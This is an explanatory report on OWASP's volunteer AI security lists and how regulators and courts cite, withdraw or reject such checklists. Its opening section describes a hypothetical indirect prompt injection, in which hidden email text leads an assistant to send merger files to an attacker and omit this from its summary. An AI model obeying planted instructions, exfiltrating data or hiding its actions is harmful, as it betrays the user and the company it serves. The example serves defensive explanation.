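# Volunteer-written AI security checklists in regulation: what they cover, how they age and how they are audited

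## What the checklists are and who writes them

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a US-based non-profit foundation whose volunteers publish free guidance on building secure software. It is best known for its top-ten lists, short documents that rank the ten risks a group of practitioners considers most serious in one kind of system. The first, for web applications, dates from 2003. Since 2023 OWASP's volunteers have also written lists for artificial intelligence, including the LLM Top 10, for applications built on large language models (the programs behind chatbots), and the Agentic Top 10, for AI systems that take actions as well as write text. Developers use the lists to learn what can go wrong. Regulators and auditors have begun to use them too, for purposes the lists were not designed to serve.

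### A hidden instruction in an email

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant made up of a language model and three tools, which read the user's mailbox, search the company's files and send messages. Every morning an employee asks it to summarise the new mail and answer anything routine. Because the model can act through its tools, the assistant is an AI agent. In introducing its Agentic Top 10, OWASP (2025) describes agents as systems that "plan, act, and make decisions across complex workflows".

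Suppose a stranger sends an employee an email that looks like an ordinary newsletter. Below the last line, the stranger has hidden a paragraph in white text on a white background, instructing the employee's AI assistant to find the files on the coming merger, send them to a given address and leave this out of the summary. The model receives the email, the employee's request and the developer's standing instructions all as text, and no reliable barrier separates the instructions from the material to be summarised. If the model follows the hidden paragraph, it finds the files and sends them to the attacker. The attacker needs no password or flaw in the mail server, only the employee's email address.

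This is prompt injection, in which text makes a language model depart from the instructions its developer intended. If an employee typed such text into the assistant, the injection would be direct. The stranger's version is *indirect* prompt injection, because the text sits in material that the model reads in the course of its work. The attacker could equally have used a web page, a shared document or the description of a tool. In Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*, John Sotiropoulos, one of the core group behind the first LLM Top 10, explained that prompt injection heads the ranking because developers face it "regardless of what model you use".

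The loss of the files also depended on the assistant having a sending tool. Without it, the assistant might have followed the same paragraph and produced nothing worse than a misleading summary. OWASP's volunteers list this as a separate risk called excessive agency, which means that an AI system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. It ranks third in the 2026 list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

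### How a volunteer project produces a list

OWASP works through projects, and counted more than 250 active ones in its annual impact report (OWASP, 2025). OWASP's *Project Policy* (2021) requires each project to have two to five leaders, who serve as individuals and not on behalf of an employer. Anyone may contribute, member or not, and the project should try to release something once a year. A project is not a legal entity, so its leaders cannot sign contracts and its money passes through the foundation. Any binding promise to a regulator, such as keeping an old edition online, would have to come from the foundation and not from the people who wrote the list.

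Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at the security firm Contrast Security, wrote version 0.1 of the LLM Top 10 alone as a weekend project in the spring of 2023. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he wrote it because there was no comprehensive resource on the vulnerabilities of language models. OWASP approved the project in May. Wilson then led a core team of 15 and more than 100 active contributors, who cut over 45 proposed vulnerabilities to ten.

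The next edition, for 2025, went through more stages, which OWASP (2024) described in a newsletter to contributors. Contributors voted on the existing entries, proposed new ones and voted on those. OWASP then planned to merge overlapping candidates and reduce their number, analyse data, hold another vote to rank the remaining entries, edit the text and publish. When OWASP (2024) announced the finished list in November 2024, Wilson described the process as one of "brainstorming sessions, voting, and real-world feedback".

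Merging candidates takes judgement. Two of the candidates in 2024 dealt with leaks of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The newsletter's editor, Krishna Sankar, suggested covering these leaks in three existing entries, but they have their own entry in the published edition. Two other candidates dealt with autonomous agents, which Sankar said were rising in importance, but neither became an entry. Both outcomes are defensible. But because of those discussions, a company that goes through the 2025 list line by line will look for a leaked system prompt and will find no line headed "agents".

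For the 2026 edition, the project added a record of real incidents as a check on the vote. The vote still carries three-quarters of the weight, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the new edition by the security vendor Invicti.

The volunteers choose and rank the risks by ballot, but they settle most other questions by what OWASP's *Project Governance* calls "lazy consensus". Any community member may make a proposal, usually on the chat service Slack, and the others are taken to agree if nobody objects during a waiting period of at least 72 hours. Questions of strategy or legal standing need a formal vote. Everyone may speak in it, but only the leads of the various initiatives, the core management team and the board have binding votes. A lead may convene a board of outside experts to check a draft, but the rules do not require it. The rules also set no quotas for countries,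 industries, or the balance between sellers and buyers of security products.

According to OWASP's *Becoming a Project Contributor*, newcomers need neither OWASP membership nor a signed agreement to join; they pick a working group and offer to help, or "lurk" until they see a gap. OWASP's page for the LLM Top 10 lists a workstream and Slack channel for each of the ten entries. This openness brings in people who attack and defend AI systems for a living, whom a slower, more formal committee might struggle to attract. It also makes it hard to tell how many people contribute. OWASP (2026) credits "hundreds of AI security experts" with the current edition. The 30,000 members in the press release's headline (OWASP, 2026) are the project's LinkedIn members, most of whom may not have written or voted on anything.

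OWASP's draft *Project Handbook* treats "flagship" status as a sign of a project's strategic importance, separate from its three levels of maturity (incubator, lab and production). An outsider could easily mistake the label for a mark of quality. In February 2025, the vice chair of OWASP's board, Springett (2025), in *Flagship status for two AI projects*, asked the project committee to consider the LLM Top 10, then at lab level, and another AI project still at the incubator stage. After the committee met, Björn Kimminich replied that the decision belonged to the board alone because it involved "strategic or political factors". Both projects became flagships within weeks.

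### The AI documents and their neighbours

The LLM Top 10 is now part of a larger body, the GenAI Security Project. According to OWASP (2025), the volunteers expanded beyond the list in early 2024 and began writing for security chiefs and compliance officers as well. Their first publications for these readers included a governance checklist and a guide to deepfake incidents. The same project published the Agentic Top 10 in December 2025, with input from more than 100 experts. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition distinguishes the two lists by the model's role. The LLM Top 10 covers a model used as a component inside an application, while the Agentic Top 10 covers a model that has tools and memory and acts on other systems. The email assistant falls under both lists because its model misreads a message and its tools then send files out of the company.

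OWASP's Machine Learning Security Top 10 covers machine learning systems in general, so it would also apply to a spam filter that learns from past mail. An attacker might deceive such a filter with odd spellings or corrupt it through its training data. OWASP still marks the list as a draft under frequent modification, so a regulator that needs a stable text to cite would do better with a different one.

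The AI Exchange, the incubator project that became a flagship alongside the LLM Top 10, is closer to a handbook than a list. Rob van der Veer, a software engineer who also works on formal standards, founded it in 2022. The home page of OWASP's *AI Exchange* gives its length as 384 pages. Over 170 selected authors revise it continuously, according to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, and it covers every type of AI. Its chapter *Input threats*, for example, covers prompt injection alongside evasion (inputs crafted to get past an automated decision) and the copying of a model. The editors contrast this breadth with "a top 10 which is more for awareness" and warn that the LLM Top 10 is deliberately incomplete. The Exchange also has a route into regulation that the lists lack, an official partnership through which it has contributed 70 pages to a draft European security standard for the EU's AI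 Act.

Two other bodies publish documents that often appear beside OWASP's. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS groups techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve and has no top ten. An analyst reconstructing the theft of the merger files would use it to describe each step. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to how an organisation should identify, measure and handle the risks of AI. OWASP's volunteers link the entries of the 2026 LLM Top 10 to both documents, but these links don't give the list the standing of a government publication.

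### Awareness lists, verification standards and management systems

An *awareness list*, such as the LLM Top 10, is a short ranked list of risks that informs readers and has no criteria for passing or failing. A *verification standard* is a set of requirements, each worded so that a tester can check it. OWASP's standard for web applications is the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), which it describes as a basis for testing technical security controls. A *management-system standard* sets requirements for an organisation rather than a product. One for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says covers "establishing, implementing, maintaining, and continually improving" a system for managing AI. arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* makes the same distinction in conventional security, where ISO/IEC 27001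 deals with organisational controls and ASVS gives developers requirements they can apply directly to code.

The three lead to very different work when applied to the email assistant. A developer who reads the LLM Top 10 learns that an incoming message can carry instructions, finds a few attack scenarios and suggested countermeasures, and has to judge when she has done enough. A tester can use OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS), the AI counterpart of ASVS. Version 1.0 contains 191 requirements at three levels of strictness, including "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." The tester asks for the schedule, examines the assistant's credentials and records a yes or a no. An auditor working from ISO/IEC 42001 would want to know whether the company assessed the assistant's risks and who is responsible for it, and might complete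 the audit without sending the assistant any hostile messages.

A requirement that a tester can check may still not prevent the attack. An assistant whose credentials rotate every week would still have forwarded the merger files. A tester would also need other chapters of AISVS, which deal with untrusted input and the powers of agents. Unlike an awareness list, the verification standard offers a shared idea of what it means to meet each requirement.

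OWASP calls its web Top 10 "primarily an awareness document" and says that anyone who uses it as a coding or testing standard should regard it as "the bare minimum". In an interview with Pivot Point Security (2020), a main contributor to both the Top 10 and ASVS compared the list to a rough map of "the places you're most likely to get mugged in". Its entries are risks, and some are hard to test for. Most tests cannot assess insecure design, an entry in the 2021 edition. A scanning tool can detect that a program keeps no log, but finding out whether anyone would spot a serious breach in the logs requires interviews and a sample of past incident responses. OWASP considers ASVS the only acceptable choice for tool vendors and calls claims of full Top 10 coverage "simply untrue".

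OWASP began its web list to raise awareness, but in the 2017 edition it acknowledged that the list had become "the de facto application security standard". It wrote that edition's entries "in a testable way" to help organisations adopt the list (OWASP, 2017). The categories have since grown broader. Half of the 2025 categories each cover more than 30 catalogued types of software weakness, according to NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), which takes the perspective of people who test systems by attacking them. NVISO advises clients not to order a test "according to the Top 10".

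OWASP applies the label "awareness" to its AI lists as well as its web list, giving it as the focus of both the LLM Top 10 and the Agentic Top 10 in its comparison of AISVS with other documents. The LLM Top 10 "does not impose rules or certification requirements", according to OECD's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools.

Wilson, who founded the LLM Top 10, nevertheless told Infosecurity Magazine in 2023 that he hoped standards bodies and regulators would build on it. By then, the US Department of Health and Human Services had already referred to a draft, version 0.5, in an advisory. A regulator can recommend the list as it is, but one that requires companies to follow it must also decide which edition counts, what a company has to do to satisfy each entry, and who judges whether it has done so. The volunteers wrote the list to raise awareness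 and did not set out to answer those questions.

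## What regulators' texts say about the lists

An official text can give an outside list one of five levels of force. The strongest is a binding duty, where a company must act on the list or face a penalty. The second level covers safe harbours and presumptions of conformity, which give a company legal protection if it follows the named document but leave it free to choose another method. At the third level, the list is evidence of reasonable care, and a regulator or claimant uses it to argue that a company should have known about a danger. The fourth is voluntary guidance, which recommends the list but attaches no consequence to ignoring it. The last is express refusal, where a regulator tells auditors not to rely on the list.

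The level affects what would happen to the company whose email assistant sent the merger files to a stranger. Under a binding duty, a regulator could penalise the company for neglecting prompt injection even if nothing had leaked. Under a safe harbour, the company's lawyers would try to prove that it had followed the named document. If the list were only evidence of care, it would come up after the leak, in a dispute about what the company should have done.

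No known rule in force requires a company to follow the LLM Top 10 or the Agentic Top 10. Most official writing about the AI lists is guidance, and the one government control that came close to a requirement lasted about eighteen months.

### Binding duties

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, publishes the Information Security Manual, a catalogue of numbered controls for government systems and anyone else who adopts it. In one of these, ISM-1923, ASD called on developers to mitigate the LLM Top 10 when building applications on large language models. ASD probably added the control in June 2024, because the control numbered just before it has that date. It withdrew ISM-1923 in the manual's *December 2025 changes* (2025).

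ASD describes the controls in its manual as recommendations. While ISM-1923 was among them, it bound an organisation only where a law, a government policy or a contract required the organisation to apply the manual. An assessor working under such a requirement would have had to decide from a one-sentence control whether a developer had "mitigated" ten risks. For prompt injection, which nobody knows how to prevent completely, one assessor might have accepted a filter on incoming text, while another might have required the developer to remove the assistant's ability to send messages.

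ASD gave no reason for the withdrawal. In the same update, it added eleven AI controls of its own, most of which are easier to check. For example, developers should verify where a model's training data came from and limit how often users can query it. ASD grouped most of the new controls under headings that are also names of entries in the 2025 LLM Top 10, such as "Unbounded consumption" (running up a victim's costs or exhausting its service) and "Excessive agency". Together with an older control on prompt injection, the headings correspond to six of the ten entries. Misinformation and leaks of the system prompt are among the entries without a heading. ASD seems to have kept many of the volunteers' categories but written its own requirements.

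The September 2026 edition of *Guidelines for software development*, part of ASD's Information security manual, added four more controls for AI agents. One restricts agents to "the minimum set of tools, functions and permissions" they need, so an assessor of the email assistant would ask whether it had to be able to send messages at all. Another, which is harder to satisfy, requires that material an agent retrieves be "prevented from modifying or overriding system instructions", although ASD warns in the same chapter that cleaning such material "cannot be relied upon" to make it trustworthy. So even a control that a regulator writes itself can be one that no tester can fully confirm.

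OWASP's two AI lists now appear in the manual as further reading. Several of its other documents are still controls.

| OWASP document | What it contains | Status in the September 2026 manual |
|---|---|---|
| Application Security Verification Standard | Testable requirements for web applications | Control: developers use it |
| Mobile Application Security Verification Standard | Testable requirements for mobile applications | Control: developers use it |
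| Top 10 Proactive Controls | Ten defensive practices | Control: developers use it |
| Web Top 10 | Ten risks | Control: developers mitigate them |
| API Security Top 10 | Ten risks of interfaces between programs | Control: developers mitigate them |
| LLM Top 10 | Ten risks | Further reading; a control until December 2025 |
| Agentic Top 10 | Ten risks | Further reading |

The web Top 10 is also an awareness list, and the control that cites it has the same form as the one ASD withdrew, so ASD evidently does not object to awareness lists as controls in general. A simpler explanation for the withdrawal is that ASD's own AI controls made the citation redundant, while nobody has reviewed the older web controls in the same way.

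Indian finance offers clearer examples of duties built on outside lists, though again not on AI lists. The National Stock Exchange of India's *Cyber Security and Cyber Resilience Audit of Trading Members* (2026) sets out the questions that auditors must answer about the exchange's brokers. For brokers in the highest of three size classes, the auditor must ask whether the broker follows the latest version of the CIS Controls "or equivalent standards". The CIS Controls are a prioritised set of security measures published by the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit. The auditor marks each item compliant, non-compliant or not applicable, and must justify any item marked not applicable. An annex sets out financial penalties and disciplinary action for non-compliance in brokers' audit submissions.

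The web Top 10 itself appears in a separate National Stock Exchange of India document on firms that supply software to brokers. These firms must have their running products tested against "leading vulnerability sources, such as OWASP Top 10". The words "such as" allow the tester to use another source instead. A drafter could easily name the LLM Top 10 in a similar sentence.

New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies requires secure development practices, and the US security rule for health data requires "reasonable and appropriate" safeguards, but neither names an OWASP list. The US defence department bases its security scheme for contractors on a NIST publication, SP 800-171. A binding citation could still exist in a sector regulator's circular, in Hong Kong or Korea for instance, or in a procurement contract, since the payment card industry used contracts to make its own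 security standard binding on shops. Without a known binding citation, the effects of the AI lists as rules have to be inferred from older lists and from the weaker ways in which officials already use them.

### From the AI Exchange to a presumption of conformity

The European Union is where OWASP's volunteers have come closest to writing law, though without any citation of their top-ten lists. The EU's AI Act sets general cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and European standards bodies are writing the detail. A finished standard becomes a harmonised standard once the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows it is then presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it must then show for itself that it meets those requirements.

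A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, is preparing the relevant draft, prEN 18282. A working group on the cybersecurity of AI systems is doing the detailed work. Rob van der Veer, the founder of OWASP's AI Exchange, represented the Netherlands in that group and brought the Exchange's material to it. In *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, an email to OWASP's board, van der Veer (2024) wrote that OWASP's involvement "depended completely" on him and that some participants did not take OWASP seriously because it was not an official standards body.

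OWASP therefore applied in January 2024 to become a liaison organisation, an outside body that can formally take part in the work but not vote. The national members approved the application after six weeks. For about $700 a year per working group, OWASP can see the group's documents, submit contributions and attend its meetings. Van der Veer told the board that OWASP's material would no longer count as "something that Rob and his team have been preparing". The national standards bodies still decide whether the text becomes a standard.

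Van der Veer (2025) reported to the board in *OWASP's role in standardization* that by February 2025 the material had gone into two drafts: ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and the security standard for the AI Act. The working group had approved the AI Act draft, and the Commission and EU countries had begun to review it. *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (SANS Institute, 2026), which announces a new coordinating group for AI security bodies, describes van der Veer as both founder of the AI Exchange and "co-editor of the EU AI Act security standard".

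There is a good argument for this overlap, since few people know AI security well. Van der Veer told the board that the standards bodies needed outside experts to write about it, and by May 2024 he had gathered 35 of them in the Exchange. But he helps both to produce a large source of material and to edit the text that draws on it. He also had OWASP's reputation in mind, listing "great exposure for OWASP" as a benefit of the liaison and later proposing a publicity campaign around the draft. The national bodies' votes offer some protection against undue influence, provided that enough of those bodies have experts who can challenge the text.

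CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the version of prEN 18282 that the committee sent out for comment, has no normative references, meaning outside documents that users must also apply to comply with the standard. It therefore doesn't incorporate the AI Exchange or any OWASP list by reference. Anything the volunteers contributed is now part of the committee's own wording. Van der Veer had described the Exchange's content as "Free of copyright and attribution", which allowed the committee to rewrite it.

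Using volunteers' work this way has different consequences from citing it. If OWASP's volunteers revise the Exchange next month, the European text stays the same until the committee changes it, so companies don't immediately acquire new obligations. But readers can't easily trace a requirement back to the people who first wrote it, or see whether those people have since changed their minds. Finding out how much of prEN 18282 comes from OWASP would require comparing the two texts passage by passage.

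The draft is also much closer to a verification standard than to a top-ten list. A company first describes its system and the circumstances of its use, then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, works out which risks matter, chooses measures and tests them against acceptance criteria. The committee organises most of the measures by five problems: corrupted training data, corrupted models, inputs crafted to cause mistakes, attacks that extract confidential information, and flaws in the model. For each, it sets out ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack.

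The draft standard covers language models rather briefly. The committee defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but its section on threats to generative AI starts on page 35 and ends by page 36. Measures against corrupted training data take up more than two pages. If a technique is not "reasonably attainable", a company may use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. Two companies with similar systems could therefore both follow the standard and end up with different defences.

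prEN 18282 does not yet give a presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC warn on its cover that it "shall not be referred to as a European Standard", and it will have legal effect only if it is completed and the Commission then cites it. Its main audience is also narrower than OWASP's, because the committee wrote it for high-risk systems. That class would not usually include an ordinary office email assistant, though developers of other systems may also use the document.

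American safe harbours work on a similar principle. Ohio's 2018 data protection law gives a company a defence against certain lawsuits after a data breach if its written security programme reasonably conforms to one of several named frameworks. These include NIST publications, the ISO/IEC 27000 family and the CIS Controls, so documents from outside government can qualify. OWASP's lists are not named, and they would fit badly because Ohio's legislators wanted frameworks that cover a whole organisation's security, not a ranking of ten risks in one type of software.

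### Evidence of reasonable care

A list can matter in a legal dispute even when no rule mentions it. Many laws require "reasonable" security and leave regulators and courts to decide what that meant for a particular company at the time. A well-known public list helps them answer part of that question, whether the company should have foreseen the danger.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used OWASP's web list in this way in January 2017, when it sued D-Link, a maker of routers and internet-connected cameras. The FTC alleged that D-Link had failed to guard against well-known flaws, including fixed passwords built into camera software and command injection, in which an attacker gets a device to run the attacker's own instructions. In its complaint, the FTC wrote that OWASP had ranked such flaws "among the most critical and widespread web application vulnerabilities since at least 2007".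 The FTC used the ranking to support its claim that D-Link faced a foreseeable risk, but did not argue that D-Link had a duty to follow OWASP.

No court decided how much weight the ranking deserved. A judge dismissed the FTC's unfairness claim in September 2017 for reasons related to consumer harm, and the parties settled the rest of the case in 2019. The complaint is good evidence of how a regulator may use a list, but much weaker evidence of how a judge would respond.

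The argument applies easily to AI. OWASP has listed prompt injection as a leading risk since 2023, so the company with the email assistant would struggle to call the hidden paragraph unforeseeable. The list would help the company's defence much less, because even if the company had read all ten entries, it would still have to show that its measures were adequate, and an awareness list sets no standard that it could claim to have met.

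In a data breach report of February 2016, California's attorney general described the CIS Controls, of which there were then twenty, as a minimum level of security for organisations that hold personal information. Failing to implement all the controls that apply to an organisation, according to the report, "constitutes a lack of reasonable security". This was the opinion of the state's chief law enforcement officer and had no statute or regulation behind it, but companies could see from it how the office might judge them after a breach.

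The statement applies more easily to the CIS Controls than it would to an OWASP ranking. A control is something an organisation does, such as keeping an inventory of its devices, so an investigator can check whether it was done. An OWASP entry such as "Excessive agency" describes something that can go wrong. Somebody would have to turn each of the ten risks in the LLM Top 10 into actions, as ASD did when it replaced its own citation, before an attorney general could call failure to implement the list unreasonable.

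California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, brings outside documents into the law more loosely. Developers of the most powerful AI models must publish a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must describe how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The statute names no OWASP document and lets each developer decide which practices to describe. Developers risk a civil penalty if they don't comply with their own frameworks, so one that promised to test every release against the LLM Top 10 would be legally bound to do it. The statute covers hardly any of the thousands of companies that build applications on other firms' models, even though OWASP wrote the list for them.

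It is also unclear how much consensus there is to incorporate. In April 2026 the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, announced a group that brings together OWASP, NIST, the Center for Internet Security and four other bodies that publish guidance on AI security. They formed it because their guidance was growing faster than anyone was coordinating it. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at SANS, said that students who asked which framework to follow "get different answers from their respected sources". One of the group's first tasks was to agree on definitions of "safety", "security" and "risk". A lawyer could cite the LLM Top 10's hundreds of contributors as evidence of an industry consensus, but an opponent could reply that the bodies publishing related guidance had not yet agreed on basic terms.

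### Voluntary guidance in Singapore and the UK

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) published guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024, with a companion guide that drew on OWASP's lists for machine learning and generative AI. In June 2026 it added a supplement on AI agents, introduced in *Securing Agentic AI* (CSA, 2026). Under the supplement, an owner maps what the agent does, looks for points where an attacker could interfere, and then chooses controls for each stage of development. For the email assistant, the map would trace the path from the incoming message through the model and the file search to the sending tool, so it would include the stranger's route even if the owner had never read a list of ten risks.

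CSA consulted on a draft from October to December 2025. The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, AmChamSG (2026), began its response by praising the confirmation that the addendum was "not intended as a mandatory implementation document". It also liked the addendum's worked scenarios and focus on risk. Business groups can readily praise guidance they are free to ignore, so this response is weak evidence of how they would receive the same text as a rule.

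The UK government chose a voluntary code of practice for AI security, with thirteen principles, and commissioned a guide to implementing it. John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos who had belonged to the core group behind the first LLM Top 10, wrote the guide, and officials reviewed each version. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists three OWASP documents among its references: the AI Exchange, the LLM Top 10 and the draft Machine Learning Security Top 10.

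All three are there to help the reader. The references are "not an exhaustive list", and companies may meet the code in ways that the guide does not mention. Sotiropoulos helped to write the LLM Top 10 and was well placed to know its gaps. He does not name it when he refers readers to "complete taxonomies" of threats, but lists the AI Exchange, MITRE's ATLAS and a NIST publication.

The guide and its references would also make a poor audit checklist. Sotiropoulos gives examples for four kinds of organisation, from a shop with a chatbot to a company that sells access to its own model, and suggests that readers use them to plan tests. But he does not explain how to verify that a company conforms to each provision, and expressly leaves this to standards bodies and the certification industry.

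Guidance of this kind can become stricter over time. The UK government intended from the start that its code would be the basis of a specification from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), and that the guide would contribute to a companion document. ETSI published the specification, TS 104 223, in 2025 and then developed it into a full European Standard, EN 304 223. ETSI adopted the code's thirteen principles, which are not a version of OWASP's ten entries. Many of the provisions now contain the word "shall", which in a standard marks a requirement for anyone who claims to conform.

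EN 304 223 is voluntary in law unless a contract or another rule requires it. It also does not offer the legal protection that prEN 18282 may one day give, because the European Commission addressed its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI. A company could conform fully to the ETSI standard and still have to show separately that a high-risk system meets the Act. The two documents have similar titles and overlapping subjects, so a buyer who sees "European Standard" in a vendor's brochure may assume more legal protection than EN 304 223 gives.

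### India's refusal

India's national cyber security agency, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), has taken the clearest position on short lists by rejecting them as audit standards. CERT-In accredits, or "empanels", the firms that audit the security of government bodies and many private companies. In section 8 of its *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (2025), CERT-In tells these firms that "limited lists such as OWASP Top 10, SANS Top 25 and similar" should not serve "as standards or references for audits". The SANS Top 25 ranks common programming weaknesses.

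CERT-In's instruction not to audit by OWASP's rankings appears in guidelines issued under India's Information Technology Act. CERT-In describes the guidelines as binding on accredited auditors and the organisations they audit, where the relevant provisions cover them, and an auditor that ignores them puts its accreditation at risk. This makes the instruction one of the most forceful official statements on the rankings. However, CERT-In worded it with "should", while some neighbouring requirements use "must" and "shall", so an auditor might argue that it allows exceptions.

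CERT-In recommends four of OWASP's longer documents, which testers can work through: the Web Security Testing Guide, the ASVS, a testing guide for mobile applications and a model for assessing how securely a company builds and releases software. It also requires a checklist for some audits. When auditors examine critical government systems that hold sensitive personal data, they must by default cover a government checklist of 282 points.

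CERT-In objects to incompleteness. It wants audits to include the "discovery of all known vulnerabilities", and an auditor who stops after ten categories will miss any vulnerabilities outside them. It raises the same concern elsewhere in the section, where it discourages audits that rely only on automated tools and warns against audits that organisations commission merely to satisfy a regulator. OWASP gives testers much the same warning about its own web list.

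India's financial sector has since adopted the guidelines. In its April 2026 circular, the National Stock Exchange of India tells brokers that they "shall follow" CERT-In's guidelines "as published by CERT-In from time to time". A broker's auditor is therefore not supposed to use the OWASP Top 10 as a reference, but the exchange's document on software suppliers names it as a source to scan against. The two can be reconciled because a scan is only one part of an audit, but a supplier that has passed the scan may be surprised when a broker's auditor gives the result little weight.

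CERT-In does not mention the LLM Top 10 by name, but "and similar" probably covers a list of ten risks published by OWASP. The guidelines also cover audits of AI systems, which are to examine, among other things, "resilience to adversarial manipulation". CERT-In names longer documents that auditors should use instead of a short list for web and mobile applications, but it names none for AI, unless its general mention of ISO/IEC standards includes ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard. The demand for "all known vulnerabilities" is also harder to apply to AI systems. A tester can compare a web server's software with a public catalogue of known flaws, but no catalogue could list every way to word a hidden instruction.

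## Fixed or latest edition in law and court rulings

A regulator that wants to make the LLM Top 10 mandatory has to decide which edition counts, since OWASP's volunteers have published three since 2023. A *fixed-edition reference* names one dated edition. Companies can see which text they must follow, but they must keep following it after it has been replaced. A *latest-edition reference* points to whatever edition is current. The National Stock Exchange of India uses one when it has auditors ask large brokers about the latest version of the CIS Controls. Such a rule stays current, but whenever the authors revise their document they also change the law, without official notice or a vote by elected officials.

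Drafters can avoid both problems with an *open-ended reference*, which calls for good practice without naming a particular document. California's SB 53 does this with the words "industry-consensus best practices". An open-ended duty cannot go out of date, and no private group controls it. But a company cannot be sure what the duty requires until a regulator or court decides, often after something has gone wrong.

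Incorporation by reference makes an outside document part of a rule by citing it instead of copying it. The reference can be to a fixed edition or to the latest one. If a rule names a list without a date, readers have to work out which the drafter meant.

### The US federal rule

When a US federal agency incorporates a publication into a regulation by reference, the reference covers only the edition that the Director of the Federal Register approved, not later revisions, under part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018). A later section of the same part requires the agency to give the publication's title, date and edition, state that the publication is a requirement, and explain where readers can get a copy. A federal agency therefore cannot write "the current LLM Top 10" into a regulation and have the requirement change whenever OWASP updates the list.

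The drawback is that to adopt a new edition, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and issue a final rule. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, studied how agencies handle updates and published its advice as Recommendation 2011-5. Some agencies make "equivalency determinations", in which they decline to penalise a company for following a newer edition that they judge at least as good as the one in the regulation. Others join the meetings where a standard is revised, so they know what changes to expect. For uncontroversial updates, ACUS recommended direct final rulemaking, in which a rule takes effect without the usual proposal stage unless someone objects.

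ACUS also proposed that Congress create a faster way for agencies to adopt revised standards. Anyone could petition an agency to adopt a new edition, but the petitioner would have to compare it with the old one and set out the changes and their costs and benefits. The agency would publish the petition and take comments. It could then issue a final rule if it found the update beneficial and consistent with the regulation's purpose.

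Two of ACUS's drafting recommendations would be awkward to apply to an awareness list such as the LLM Top 10. The first is that agencies check whether the outside document's wording is mandatory or advisory, and specify which parts become compulsory. The LLM Top 10 only suggests countermeasures, so a drafter would have to decide which ones a company must carry out. The second is that agencies explain the legal effect of any documents that the incorporated one cites. If an agency incorporated the 2026 edition, a company would want to know whether it also had to follow the MITRE and NIST documents linked to each entry.

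### Protz and the "most recent edition"

The federal publishing rule does not apply to state legislatures, and some have written latest-edition references into their statutes. Pennsylvania did so in a 1996 law on benefits for injured workers. Once a worker had received total disability benefits for 104 weeks, the employer could demand a medical examination. A physician then rated the worker's impairment using "the most recent edition" of an American Medical Association (AMA) handbook, the *Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment*. A worker rated below 50% was moved to partial disability, which paid the same weekly amount but stopped after 500 weeks.

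Mary Ann Protz injured her knee in 2007 while working for a school district, according to the case summary in Justia's *Protz v. Workers Compensation Appeals Board (majority)*. In 2011 a physician rated her impairment at 10% under the sixth edition of the Guides, which the AMA had published in 2008. The legislators had voted in 1996, when the fourth edition was current, so they had not seen the method that limited her benefits.

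The Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down the provision in June 2017. *Nondelegation in Pennsylvania* (Wecht and McIntyre, 2023), by Justice David Wecht, who wrote the majority opinion, and his law clerk, explains that only the legislature may make law, but it may leave the details to others if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. Pennsylvania's legislators had given the AMA none. They had expressed no preference about how to grade impairments and set no limits on what the AMA could put in the Guides. They also had not required the AMA to hold hearings, accept public comments or give reasons that a court could review. The AMA was free to revise the Guides "once every ten years or once every ten weeks", as the majority opinion put it in a passage quoted in *Pennsylvania AFL-CIO v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* (Cohn Jubelirer, 2019).

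The court thought the clause would have failed even if the AMA had been part of the government, so it left open whether a legislature may ever delegate power to a private body.

A lower court had tried to save the provision by reading "most recent edition" as the fourth edition. The Supreme Court rejected that reading because the legislators plainly had not meant it, and struck down the whole section. For the next sixteen months, Pennsylvania's employers had no statutory basis for impairment ratings under any edition. A legislature that uses a latest-edition reference may therefore lose the entire duty, including the part it had read and approved.

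The legislature repaired the law in October 2018 by naming the "6th edition (second printing April 2009)". It also lowered the threshold from 50% to 35%, which let more workers keep their total disability status. A worker with Protz's rating of 10% would still have fallen below the threshold, and physicians went back to the handbook they had used before the ruling. This time, however, elected legislators had chosen a text they could read first. A federation of trade unions challenged the new law, but Cohn Jubelirer, writing for the Commonwealth Court, held that a legislature that adopts an existing standard is exercising its power, not delegating it. The state's Supreme Court affirmed her ruling in 2020.

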